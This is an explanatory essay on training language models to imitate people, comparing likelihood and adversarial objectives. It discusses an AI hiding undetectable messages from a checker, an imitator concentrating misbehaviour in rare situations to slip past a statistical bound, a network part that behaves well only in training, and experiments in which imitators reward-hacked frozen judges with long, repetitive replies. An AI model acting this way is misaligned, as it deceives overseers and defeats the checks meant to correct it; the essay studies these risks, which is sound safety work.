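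A simplified version of the proof shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a discriminator has a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, so there are 2^16,000,000 possible discriminators. For each one, the chance that its average score on m random letters is off by more than 0.1 is at most 2e^(−0.02m). Once m exceeds about 555 million, these chances add up to less than 1 across all the possible discriminators, so at least one list of m letters must pass every one of them.

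A set of 555 million letters is a tiny share of what a person could write. If the person's letters are 200 tokens long, with an average surprise of 2 nats per token, they are spread over roughly 10¹⁷⁴ possibilities. Training the discriminator on more of the person's letters doesn't help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters.

The number of outputs in the theorem is sufficient but may not be necessary, so real generators can collapse much further, as the face generators did. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a list, but it does show that a discriminator reduced to guessing is weak evidence of variety. Arora and colleagues add that people may be fooled in the same way. If human vision works like a moderately sized network, pictures that fool such a network will look real to us even when the generator hasn't learned the true distribution.

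A discriminator of unlimited size would create another problem, because it could memorize the recorded answers, score them 1 and everything else 0, and so separate even a perfect imitator from the records. Arora and colleagues prove that a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.693 nats, the maximum, from any finite sample of itself. A limited discriminator avoids this problem if there are at least m recorded answers, because its average score on them is then close to its average score on all the answers the person might give. But for the same reason, it would fail to detect an imitator that recited the records.

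Arora and colleagues suggested training a mixture of several generators against several discriminators. On small photographs, a mixture of five generators scored 7.72 on a standard measure of quality and variety, compared with 7.16 for a single generator, 7.34 for a single generator five times the usual size, and 11.24 for real photographs. Arora and Zhang later applied the birthday test to a mixture of three generators trained on faces. Samples of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time, as they did for the ordinary generator, so there was no sign of greater variety.

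### Limits on computation

A larger discriminator could detect an imitator that recites letters from a list. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes differences that no discriminator of practical size could find, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

The argument uses pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. Suppose a person fills a page with the results of 1,000 coin tosses. An imitator tosses only 100 coins and computes 1,000 results from them. The imitator can write at most 2¹⁰⁰ different pages, or about 10³⁰, while the person can write 2¹⁰⁰⁰. All but about one in ten million of the person's pages differ in more than 300 places from every page the imitator can write.

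A discriminator could expose the imitator by checking a page against all 10³⁰ pages the imitator can produce, but no computer could do this in practical time. If the pseudorandom generator is secure, every faster test fails. The same imitator would be rejected under maximum likelihood, because it gives zero probability to almost every page the person writes.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version for continuous outputs such as pictures. They assume that secure pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. Then, for a wide range of target distributions, there is a small generator with a fixed number of layers that passes every discriminator of polynomial size, meaning one whose size grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. As the problem grows, the discriminators' advantage over guessing shrinks faster than the inverse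 of any such power. Yet the Wasserstein distance between the generator's outputs and the target stays above a positive constant. Another small network can produce the target exactly, so the failure isn't due to a lack of capacity in the generator.

The assumption is widely accepted but unproven. Several broad families of attack provably fail against the best-known candidate, which Oded Goldreich proposed. Chen and colleagues also showed that an assumption is hard to avoid, because proving outright that a generator of this kind fools even a modest class of discriminators would settle a major open question about the power of small circuits.

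They tested the construction with a version of Goldreich's generator. A discriminator network trained in the standard way couldn't tell the generator's output from random bits. They note that training may not have found the best discriminator, so a better one might still tell them apart.

None of this shows that adversarial training would lead an imitator to such a solution. An imitator that has learned to give heads and tails equal probability at each toss already matches the person, and the game does not push it to change. A difference that no efficient test can find may also have no practical effect, unless somebody has information that the discriminator lacks.

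### Content that only some readers can find

Some differences are easy to produce but hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to write novels. It could reword an obscure book, and a human checker who hasn't read the book, even one far more intelligent than the system, may take the result for original work. An adversarially trained imitator of a novelist could fool its discriminator in the same way, even if the novelist never copies.

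In a starker example, a system produces pictures of cats. The finest detail in the pictures is supposed to be random, but the system could replace it with a message that looks random to anyone without a secret key. A second system has to check the pictures for messages, but without the key it has no effective way to do so, however intelligent it is. Taylor and colleagues used this example to discuss the oversight of AI systems, and Arbital applied a similar one to human imitators.

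The adversarial objective doesn't reward such a message, because it gives pictures with and without one the same score. Any incentive to include one would have to come from elsewhere, such as a second reward for passing on information. The danger is that the discriminator would then do nothing to remove the message.

Likelihood training does penalize the message. Suppose the imitator always includes one particular 20-bit message. By chance, about one in a million of the person's pictures would contain the same message. The imitator gives all the others zero probability, so its forward KL is infinite. The training program doesn't need to find the message or have the key, because it only computes the probability the imitator gives to the person's real pictures. The variational bound also penalizes the message, since it is never higher than the log-likelihood.

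This protection is weak when messages are rare, although Arbital lists it as an advantage of likelihood scoring without qualification. If the imitator includes the message in half its pictures and otherwise matches the person, its loss rises by 0.69 nats per picture. If it includes the message in one picture in a thousand, its loss rises by only about 0.001 nats, the same as for any other act that rare. The protection also requires the imitator to sample from the same probabilities that the program scores, as a language model does at temperature 1.

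A possible remedy is to make the checker's job easier. Taylor and colleagues discuss Christiano's suggestion that a system should output a report along with its work, such as a list of the books a novel borrows from. Training would have to reward an honest report even when it lowers the novel's score. They say it is unclear what form a report should take if it also has to reveal kinds of cheating nobody anticipated.

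### Randomness computed from the question

A discriminator that sees only outputs also can't tell whether the imitator chose at random or calculated its choice. Suppose a person says yes to 80% of a set of similar questions, more or less at random. An imitator could also say yes to 80% of them by applying a complicated fixed rule to the exact wording of each question. If no efficient test can find the rule, the discriminator can't distinguish the imitator's answers from the person's.

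This imitator would score badly on likelihood. The person's answer differs from the rule's on 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 32% of the questions. If the imitator gives the rule's answer a probability of 0.999, its average loss is 2.21 nats, compared with 0.50 for an imitator that always gives yes a probability of 0.8.

The difference can matter in use, because anyone who knows the rule can predict the imitator's answer, or get a different one by changing a comma. Asking exactly the same question several times would reveal that the imitator follows a rule, since the person's answers would vary and the imitator's wouldn't. A discriminator that receives only one answer to each question never gets this evidence.

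Sampling programs normally use pseudorandom numbers too. This is harmless if the seed is unrelated to the question and nobody can predict it.

### What indistinguishability says about safety

Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator that took control of humanity and let everyone die would be easy to distinguish from a human, so training for indistinguishability aims at something safe. The latest version of their paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, but a preprint was public by April 2024.

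Suppose that, on situations drawn from the training distribution, no discriminator in some class gives the person and the imitator average scores that differ by more than ε. If the class includes a discriminator that recognizes a particular act, such as taking over a laboratory by force, the person and the imitator must commit that act at rates that differ by at most ε. If the person never does it, the imitator does it at a rate of at most ε. An act this blatant is easy to recognize. But every discriminator in the class might fail to recognize subtle sabotage, and then this argument doesn't limit its rate.

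Adversarial training also handles rare acts better than likelihood does, provided the imitator sometimes commits them in training. If the imitator commits a forbidden act in one answer in a thousand, a million sampled answers will contain about a thousand examples, and a competent discriminator will give each a very low score. Maximum likelihood never samples the imitator's answers and barely penalizes acts this rare.

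However, the limit ε is an average over training situations. An imitator can behave perfectly in most of them and concentrate its misbehaviour in a few. With ε = 0.001, these are the highest rates that the limit allows:

| Share of training situations where the act occurs | Highest rate of the act in those situations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |

In the last row, the imitator commits the act every time it meets a kind of situation that makes up 0.1% of its training. If that kind makes up 5% of the situations it meets in use, it commits the act in 5% of its answers. The limit does not constrain what the imitator does in situations that never occur in training. The same is true of maximum likelihood, because forward KL is also an average over training situations.

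A good discriminator could plausibly score answers in new situations too. For example, it could predict that a person would decline to take over a laboratory without having been trained on an example of someone declining. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't use this ability, since it scores only the imitator's answers to training questions. A developer could invent new situations and have the discriminator score the imitator's answers to them, but there would be no human answers to correct the discriminator when it generalized wrongly.

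Nobody has ever had total control over humanity, so there is no record of what a person would do with it. Cohen and Hutter rely here on the judgement that very few people would accept human extinction. That judgement is reasonable, but it covers only extinction. Some people with that much power might keep everyone alive and rule over them.

### Krueger's objection

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a good imitator could still be dangerous because of how it reaches its decisions. People plan, so a flexible model that learns to imitate their decisions will probably learn to plan too, but it is unlikely to plan in exactly the same way. A person might look only a limited time ahead, or be satisfied with limited success, and the imitator might learn to plan without that limit. Such a planner would probably seek resources and other things that are useful for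 almost any goal.

Suppose a shopkeeper orders stock by planning one week ahead. A model that plans with no time limit might place the same orders on ordinary days, but it would accept a ten-year warehouse lease that the shopkeeper would refuse. If the records contain no such offer, this model has the same likelihood as one that plans a week ahead, and no discriminator can tell the two models apart.

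Cohen and Hutter restate the objection this way: achieving a goal optimally is often a simpler concept than achieving it as a human would. They answer that no human has ever behaved optimally, because optimal behavior would include taking over the world just to make sure of success. Even a person who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from an optimal agent. They also argue that a model has to explain all its training data, and that a model that acts like a human in most situations but plans optimally in a few special ones is more complicated than one that always acts like a human.

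This reply is stronger the more often the two planners would choose differently in the recorded situations. If they differ in one decision in a thousand, 10,000 recorded decisions will contain about ten disagreements. If the unlimited planner gives the shopkeeper's real choice a probability of 0.01 in each of these, and the correct model gives it nearly 1, the unlimited planner's log-likelihood is 46 nats lower, which makes its likelihood lower by a factor of 10²⁰. But if they differ in only one decision in a million, there is a 99% chance that the records contain no disagreement.

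The reply is therefore strong when the records show the person passing up many chances to gain power. It is weaker when the person could do little except order stock, because an unlimited planner with the same few options may have no better choice. Cohen and Hutter's restatement also leaves out part of Krueger's worry. His example requires only a planner with the wrong limits, and the person's recorded acts don't have to look optimal.

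The theorem by Cohen and colleagues raises a related worry about models that start seeking reward in a new situation. An ideal Bayesian imitator rarely follows such models because they have little weight. The larger danger comes from an agent that optimizes on top of the imitator, so the theorem is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's view that imitation alone is probably safe.

Real networks may also learn in a different order from an ideal Bayesian imitator. A network could learn to plan in general before it learns the person's limits, and so plan without those limits for part of its training. This would matter most if the imitator acted in the real world during that period. Maximum likelihood training doesn't run the imitator at all, while adversarial training runs it constantly but normally sends its text only to the discriminator.

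Krueger gave several reasons why the problem might not be serious, including that mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless and that developers could prevent planning by restricting the kinds of model they train. He also pointed out that the person may know things that the imitator doesn't, in which case the imitator's solution could look very different from the person's. He said he was significantly uncertain about how much the issue matters.

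### An imitator that behaves well only in training

The hardest case for the indistinguishability argument is an imitator in which part of the network has its own goal. That part imitates the person during training so that the updates leave it unchanged, then pursues its goal once the system is in use. Because its training outputs match the person's, no test of those outputs can reveal whether it exists. Cohen and Hutter adapt this possibility from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on systems trained with reinforcement learning.

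Cohen and Hutter answer that updates that improve the imitation should gradually remove the part of the network with its own goal, or put its parameters to better use. That part would need to represent itself as being in a world that continues after the next update, which isn't necessary for predicting the person's answers. Another part of the network must do the imitating, and during training the first part would only let that output through, which a constant could also do.

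They say this second point isn't conclusive, because the two parts might share parameters. A discriminator that could read the imitator's internal activity might find evidence of such a part. But it couldn't learn to do so by the usual comparison with the person, because the records contain only the person's answers, not what went on in the person's head.

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that asks for help, which deals with new situations more directly. If it kept both the one-week planner and the unlimited planner on its list of plausible models, it would find that their predictions about the warehouse differ, and it would ask the shopkeeper.

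## Likelihood and adversarial training compared on language models

Researchers began training text generators adversarially in the mid-2010s, but for several years maximum likelihood gave better results. Pretrained language models have narrowed the gap. Recent experiments have produced conflicting results about which method is better, partly because the models were trained to imitate different targets and evaluated on different measures.

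### The first text GANs

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) trained a text generator by policy gradient, with the discriminator's score as the reward. The discriminator could score only finished texts, so after each token the program completed the text several times at random and used the average score of the completions as that token's reward. If four completions of "The dog" score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the reward for "dog" is 0.4.

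A GAN can improve its samples by making them less varied, so better-looking samples prove little. A likelihood-trained model can make the same trade by sampling at a lower temperature. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) therefore sampled every model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. The likelihood-trained models had the better curve on all the measures in the study, so they could match the GANs' quality while losing less diversity.

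*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap. Its adversarial model did slightly better than a likelihood-trained one on a measure that compares the statistics of whole sentences, but the likelihood-trained model's samples appeared more diverse on another measure. The adversarial text was slightly more coherent overall but slightly less coherent from one word to the next.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) point out in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* that these early attempts trained only small models. The imitator and the discriminator now usually both start as copies of a pretrained language model, so the imitator's first outputs are already fluent and the discriminator can already judge content as well as grammar. Reinforcement learning has also become more reliable, and developers have learned to prepare the discriminator. Damani and colleagues,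 for instance, train it alone for 20 steps before adversarial training begins.

### Copying GPT-5-Chat

Ye and colleagues used full adversarial training, in which the discriminator keeps training, to copy OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. They collected its answers to about 200,000 questions from real chatbot conversations and trained two versions of each of five smaller models on them. One version had three passes of ordinary supervised training, while the other had one supervised pass and two adversarial passes.

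GPT-4o evaluated the imitators by answering each test question itself and then grading its own answer and the imitator's for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The score is the imitator's grade as a percentage of the two grades' sum, so 50 means GPT-4o graded the imitator as highly as itself. The table gives scores and average answer lengths in tokens on 500 held-out questions.

| Imitator | Score before training | Score, supervised | Score, adversarial | Length, supervised | Length, adversarial |
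|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

Adversarial training scored higher for all five models, here and on three other sets of questions. In almost every comparison with the supervised or untrained version, human raters preferred the adversarially trained version more than half the time and the other less than 30% of the time.

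In the same table, supervised training reproduced the length of GPT-5-Chat's answers more closely than adversarial training did. GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7 on these questions with answers averaging 329 tokens, and a perfect copy would match both figures. The largest adversarial imitator scored 52.1, but its answers were 33% too long, while the supervised version's were 3% too short. Ye and colleagues suggest that adversarial training keeps the length of the model's original answers. That roughly fits the other three test sets, but on this one the adversarial imitator's answers averaged 322 tokens before training and 439 afterwards.

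Ye and colleagues also measured how many short word sequences each 14-billion-parameter imitator shared with GPT-5-Chat's answers. The supervised imitator shared more, although GPT-4o gave it a lower score. They conclude that supervised training makes a model memorize local wording, while adversarial training makes it capture overall style. But their overlap measure, the F1 score, divides the number of shared sequences by the combined length of both answers. If both imitators shared equally many sequences with GPT-5-Chat, the adversarial imitator's longer answers alone would lower its F1 score by about 16%. The experiment also has no baseline for how much two separate GPT-5-Chat answers to the same question overlap.

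In a small artificial experiment, the target was a distribution over the numbers 0 to 9 with several peaks, and the imitator could represent only a single bell curve. Supervised training spread the curve over all ten numbers, while adversarial training concentrated it on peaks it could fit, as in the example of the driver who passes a tree on either side. Ye and colleagues think this concentration makes for better copying of language models. It may well produce better answers, but the imitator loses some of what its target does. They did not test whether their language models had lost any kinds of answer.

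The sampling temperature of 0.8, which favours likely tokens, further complicates the comparison. Adversarial training could correct for this because it used samples drawn at that temperature, but supervised training could not.

The most useful result for the theory is that an imitator learned to exploit a discriminator that had stopped learning. Ye and colleagues gave the imitator one supervised pass, trained a discriminator on its outputs, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 updates, the imitator had learned to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens that scored highly but looked little like GPT-5-Chat's. This is reward hacking, in which the imitator raises its score without producing what the score was meant to measure. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of updates.

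The score also depended on the balance between the imitator and the discriminator. For the 7-billion-parameter imitator, skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below supervised training. A discriminator at least twice the imitator's size gave no benefit. The 3-billion-parameter imitator scored 47.8 against a 7-billion-parameter discriminator and 48.9 against one its own size. In the image experiments, larger discriminators had increased variety, but GPT-4o's score would not reflect such an increase.

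It is unclear how far these results apply to imitating people, because the target was another language model. GPT-5-Chat is a helpful assistant, so an imitator that becomes more helpful usually also becomes more like it, whereas an imitator of a person can become more helpful without becoming more like that person. GPT-5-Chat is also built much like its imitators, and its answers probably vary less than a person's.

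### Predicting the next line of a conversation

Gandhi and colleagues trained on DailyDialog, a set of about 13,000 short conversations that people wrote to resemble everyday talk. The imitator is given a conversation up to some point and produces the next speaker's line. All versions of the imitator started from the same assistant model with 3 billion parameters.

The researchers compared two rewards, each with and without written reasoning before the reply. One was the log-probability of the real reply. The other was a score from a fixed judge model, an untuned copy of the starting model. The judge gave up to one point for matching the real reply's meaning and up to one for including all its information.

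When the imitator writes no thoughts, training on the first reward is ordinary supervised training. When it writes thoughts, they are latent variables, and training maximizes the simple variational bound in which the imitator proposes thoughts without seeing the real reply. For each conversation, the program samples 16 thoughts and calculates the probability of the real reply after each one. It makes thoughts more likely if they gave the real reply a higher probability than average, and trains the imitator to give that reply a higher probability after each thought.

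| Training | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Supervised | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Thoughts as latent variables | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's reward, no thoughts | −4.4 | 0 |
| Judge's reward, with thoughts | −10.2 | 0 |

Gandhi and colleagues describe the log-probability measure as perplexity, which implies an average per token. If so, the typical probability the model assigned to a real token rose from about 3% before training to 18% with supervised training and 29% with latent thoughts. The gain from thoughts may be slightly larger than the table shows, because the latent-thought score of −1.24 is a lower bound on the true log-likelihood.

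For the same reason, the figure of −10.2 may exaggerate how bad the other thinking model became. This measure makes an imitator look worse than it is when each of its thoughts leads to one particular reply. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two equally likely trains of thought, the answer's probability after the second fell from 0.02 to one in a million. The answer's true log-probability would barely change, from −2.2 to −2.3 nats, but the average log-probability over the two thoughts would fall to −7.7.

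The models trained on the judge's reward clearly did badly in the human evaluation, where they never beat the real replies. Two people compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which, and chose the more natural and appropriate reply or declared a tie. The difference in win rate between supervised training and latent thoughts was 2.5 percentage points, which is well within the sampling error for 200 judgements, so the evidence for latent thoughts comes mainly from the log-probabilities.

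An example suggests what the latent thoughts contribute. In one conversation, a mother talks to a child with a rash, and in the real reply she decides to take the child to the doctor. The supervised imitator had the mother suggest that the child go to the doctor. The imitator with latent thoughts had her offer to call the doctor and stay at home.

Meanwhile, the judge's scores rose throughout training, reaching about 1.4 out of 2 without thoughts and 1.8 with them. Thinking therefore made the imitator better at exploiting the judge. It learned to write very long replies, reaffirm what the other speaker had said, ask needless questions, repeat recent lines word for word and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. The researchers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, but the imitator found others.

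The choice of criteria made this possible. Gandhi and colleagues also considered scoring style and intention, but dropped both because even Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, agreed only weakly with people on them, with correlations of about 0.35. The remaining criteria reward a reply for covering everything in the real one, and a long reply can do that without sounding like anybody.

### Rewarding replies that pass for human

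Wang and colleagues asked their judge a different question, modelled on the Turing test. The judge sees a user's earlier messages, the current conversation and two replies, one real and one from the imitator, and rates which reply the user wrote on a scale from 1 to 7. A 1 means the real reply is definitely the user's, a 4 means the judge can't tell, and a 7 means the imitator's reply is definitely the user's.

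In one example, a user who had just read an explanation of rain asked, "is it safe to drink the rain". The imitator generated a question about what the water cycle was. The judge described this as a perfectly logical follow-up but rated the pair 3, because the user always typed in lower case, often left out question marks and tended to turn to practical matters. These habits would have been of little use in judging similarity.

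The imitator, a model with 8 billion parameters, first had supervised training on real replies. Another copy of the model was given each reply and wrote a train of thought that could have led to it. A check rejected thoughts that gave away the reply's wording. The imitator learned to produce the thought and then the reply. Because the copy wrote its thoughts from the real replies, it served as a fixed recognition model, and this supervised stage was already a crude form of variational training.

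Three versions then continued training with reinforcement learning. One used the Turing-test reward, one rewarded similarity to the real reply, and one rewarded the log-probability of the real reply. The researchers tested the first two, along with the supervised model, on 360 people, who tried to pick out the real user's reply. The table shows how often they chose the imitator's reply instead, with 95% confidence intervals.

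| Training | Messages to a chatbot | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.05 |
| Similarity reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| Turing-test reward | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |

If an imitator matches the user exactly, people can only guess, and they choose its reply half the time. The higher rate on chat, 0.57, which Wang and colleagues read as a success, means that people detected a difference and more often took the imitator for the human. By this standard, the supervised model was more faithful on chat, and the Turing-test reward was a clear improvement only on Reddit.

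An imitator can win more than half the time by being more typical than the person. Suppose again that a person says yes 80% of the time. An observer compares the person's answer with the imitator's and picks the one the person gives more often, tossing a coin if they are the same. An imitator that always says yes wins half the time when the person says yes and every time when the person says no, so it wins 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 1 = 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a faithful imitator.

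A fixed judge with the same habit would train the imitator to always say yes. Wang and colleagues saw early versions earn ratings that made them look much more human than the real users, and took this as a sign of reward hacking. They therefore counted any rating above 5 as 5, which makes the reward

R = (min(rating, 5) − 1) / 6

An imitator that the judge can't tell from the user earns 0.5, and one the judge finds somewhat more convincing than the user earns 0.67. If the judge in the yes-or-no example gives 5 to the more typical answer, 4 to a tie and 3 to the less typical one, always saying yes earns 0.53 on average and a faithful imitator earns 0.50. Always saying yes would still earn more if the cap were lowered to 4, with 0.50 against 0.47 for the faithful imitator.

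A result of 50% is also weak evidence of fidelity when the observers are poor at the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a separate judge, was generally better than the human majority at spotting the real reply, so some of the imitators' replies had detectable flaws that people missed. People found Reddit comments particularly hard to judge and took about 40% longer over them.

### Why the two results seem to disagree

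Gandhi and colleagues found that training with a judge's reward ruined the imitator and training with likelihood improved it, but Wang and colleagues found that a judge's reward worked better than likelihood. Their experiments differ in so many ways that both findings can be right.

| | Gandhi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge looks for | Same meaning and information as the real reply | Which reply the user wrote |
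| Judge's size | 3 billion parameters | 397 billion parameters |
| Imitator at the start | Untuned assistant | Already trained on human replies |
| Updates on the judge's reward | 800 or more | About 100 |
| What people were asked | Which reply is more appropriate | Which reply the user wrote |

The judge's question can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' similarity reward also produced replies that passed for human about half the time. Their judge was more than 100 times larger, and a stronger judge probably helps. Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks their imitator had learned worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5.

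Wang and colleagues also blocked many of the tricks in advance. They instructed their Turing-test judge to penalize copied text, replies from the wrong speaker's point of view, invented disagreements and chatbot habits such as numbered plans and stock reassurance. The similarity judge deducted points for unsupported additions. They separately penalized chat messages shorter than 0.6 times or longer than 1.4 times the length of the real one, and set tighter limits for Reddit. In a full adversarial game, the discriminator has to learn to penalize such things by itself.

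The length penalty discourages faithful imitation. If a user answers the same message sometimes with three words and sometimes with thirty, a faithful imitator does too, but its replies will often differ in length from the recorded reply. The imitator can reduce the penalty by settling on lengths that are rarely far from the recorded one.

The amount of training may matter as much as any other factor. Wang and colleagues' imitator received roughly 100 updates, from three passes over about 4,200 chat examples in batches of 128. Ye and colleagues' imitator took about 300 updates to exploit its frozen discriminator. The settings differ too much to compare directly, but a longer run might also have revealed weaknesses in Wang and colleagues' larger judge.

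Wang and colleagues tested only part of Gandhi and colleagues' likelihood method. They left out the step that trains the imitator to give the real reply after each thought, because training was more stable without it. The reward then affected only which thoughts the imitator produced. This version did worse than the other two according to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Wang and colleagues left it out of the human test. They also did not report the probability their imitators assigned to the real replies, so we don't know whether the Turing-test reward lowered the likelihood as the judge's reward did for Gandhi and colleagues.

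Neither experiment used full adversarial training, because both kept the judge fixed. They also didn't directly measure how varied the imitator's replies were. Gandhi and colleagues' log-probabilities give some indirect evidence, since an imitator that has dropped a kind of reply scores badly whenever a real person gives it. Wang and colleagues generated one reply for each situation, at temperatures of 0.6 for chat and 0.4 for Reddit. At those temperatures, an imitator that had correctly learned that a user says yes 80% of the time would say yes 91% and 97% of the time, respectively. An imitator that had lost most of a user's variety could have done just as well in their tests.

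### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Some methods fall between the two objectives. In self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, a language model learns to prefer the recorded answers to those it wrote in the previous round. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is adversarial training in which a single network both writes the answers and judges them.

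Let qₖ be the imitator after round k. The program samples an answer ỹ from qₖ for each question and pairs it with the recorded answer y. The score of any answer is

r(x, y) = β · log[q(y|x) / qₖ(y|x)]

where q is the imitator in training and β is a number that the designer chooses. Training raises the recorded answer's score above that of ỹ, with the same pairwise loss that a separate discriminator would use. An answer's score goes up when the imitator makes it more probable than before, so training the discriminator also trains the imitator.

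As with a separate discriminator, the best score for an answer is log(p/qₖ) plus a constant for each question. If training reached it, the next imitator would be

qₖ₊₁(y|x) ∝ qₖ(y|x) · [p(y|x) / qₖ(y|x)]^(1/β)

When qₖ already equals p, the update changes nothing. When β is 1, a single round reaches p, and smaller values overshoot it. If the person says yes 80% of the time and the imitator 70%, the ideal update with β = 0.1 makes the imitator say yes 99.8% of the time, and the next round overshoots even further in the other direction. Real training usually stops long before it reaches this ideal, which limits the overshoot.

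Li and colleagues work out that the usual version of SPIN minimizes a KL divergence, and that a simpler linear version minimizes total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. They propose a version based on a χ² divergence between the person and an equal mixture of the person and the imitator. It pulls the scores of recorded answers towards a fixed maximum and those of the imitator's own answers towards a fixed minimum, so the scores can't grow without limit. In their tests, SPIN's updates started very large and then collapsed almost to zero, while the new version's stayed steady in size.

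The game provably approaches its equilibrium at a rate of 1/√K over K rounds, assuming that the class of models contains an exact match for the person. This result applies to the average of the imitators from all the rounds, but developers use the last one. The average can be right even when every imitator is wrong, as in the cycle between two answers.

The experiments used 50,000 examples from UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated by ChatGPT, so the target of imitation was again a model. After three rounds, the average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks was as follows.

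| Model | Supervised | SPIN | χ² version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 64.3% | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 73.3% | 73.4% | 74.0% |

SPIN did about as well as supervised training, and the new version did slightly better. Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of whether a model answers the way its target would.

Wu and colleagues object that SPIN treats everything the imitator writes as inferior, so it penalizes a correct answer that happens to use different words. With unlimited data this wouldn't harm a faithful imitator, because each answer would appear equally often as the recorded one and as the imitator's own, and the two effects would cancel. With only one recorded answer per question, they don't cancel, because training always favors the recorded wording over any alternative. This pushes the imitator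 to memorize the record.

Their own method has one language model play both roles in a different way. As the generator, it takes a few real examples and writes a new one. As the discriminator, it labels an example "real" or "fake", and the probability it assigns to "real" is the discriminator's output. The method beat supervised training and earlier self-play methods on tests of mathematics, science and programming, where a wrong answer is much easier to recognize than one that doesn't seem human.

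*SODA* removes the adversarial game. It also trains the imitator to prefer the target's answers to its own, but it samples the imitator's answers only once, before training. On Ye and colleagues' task of copying GPT-5-Chat, it matched or beat their published adversarial scores in 15 of 16 comparisons. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 4 hours instead of 40.

This result is surprising if GPT-4o's score measures fidelity, because the method's ideal solution is not a faithful imitator. Suppose the target gives answer A 60% of the time, the untrained imitator gives it 40%, and a supervised warm-up makes the imitator match the target perfectly. Preference training still compares the target with the untrained imitator, which gives A less often, so it pushes the imitator's rate of A above 60%, to 77% if β is 1 and almost to 100% if β is 0.1.

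Replacing the old answers with fresh ones would remove this error. But when the researchers did so partway through training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5 or 47.8, depending on the timing. According to them, the imitator's newer answers were no longer clearly worse than GPT-5-Chat's, so it learned less from comparing the two. Training a faithful imitator should eventually reach this point.

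## Combining objectives, and changing the demonstrations when the imitator cannot match them

Most recent adversarial methods for language models train with likelihood first and then with a discriminator. The second stage can undo part of what the first achieved, so developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage imitator. Combining the objectives doesn't help when the person does something the imitator can't do at all, so the person then has to demonstrate the task in a way it can match.

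### Likelihood first, then a discriminator

A discriminator can score only the letters that the imitator produces. Suppose a person opens one letter in 20 with a joke, and an untrained imitator does so once in 100,000 letters. If the imitator writes 8,000 letters, there is only an 8% chance that any of them opens with a joke, so the discriminator will probably have no jokes to reward. Likelihood training uses the person's own letters, so it raises the probability of jokes however rarely the imitator produces them. After likelihood training, about 400 of 8,000 letters should open with a joke, which gives the discriminator examples to score.

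Likelihood training needs the second stage because it never scores what the imitator produces on its own. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) gives this reason for adding a discriminator's reward to behavioural cloning. A reward earned during the imitator's own runs can teach it to return to familiar situations after a mistake. Damani and colleagues found a similar weakness in story writing. After supervised training alone, their model's stories lost coherence, got stuck in loops, and were further in style from human stories than before training. A version then trained against a discriminator stayed closer to the human stories.

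The second stage can also remove behaviour that the first stage taught. An imitator that tells jokes badly can get a higher reward by leaving them out, and once it stops sampling jokes, the discriminator can't bring them back. A developer can watch for this by measuring the loss on held-out letters that contain jokes. If the imitator's rate of jokes falls from one in 20 to one in 10,000, the loss on those letters rises by about 6.2 nats.

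### Penalizing distance from the first-stage imitator

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty. If q₀ is the first-stage imitator, the second stage maximizes

E_q[R(x, y)] − β · KL(q||q₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that maximizing the reward alone makes a language model collapse onto a degenerate distribution. With the penalty and a fixed reward, the best distribution is

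q*(y|x) ∝ q₀(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with q₀ as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

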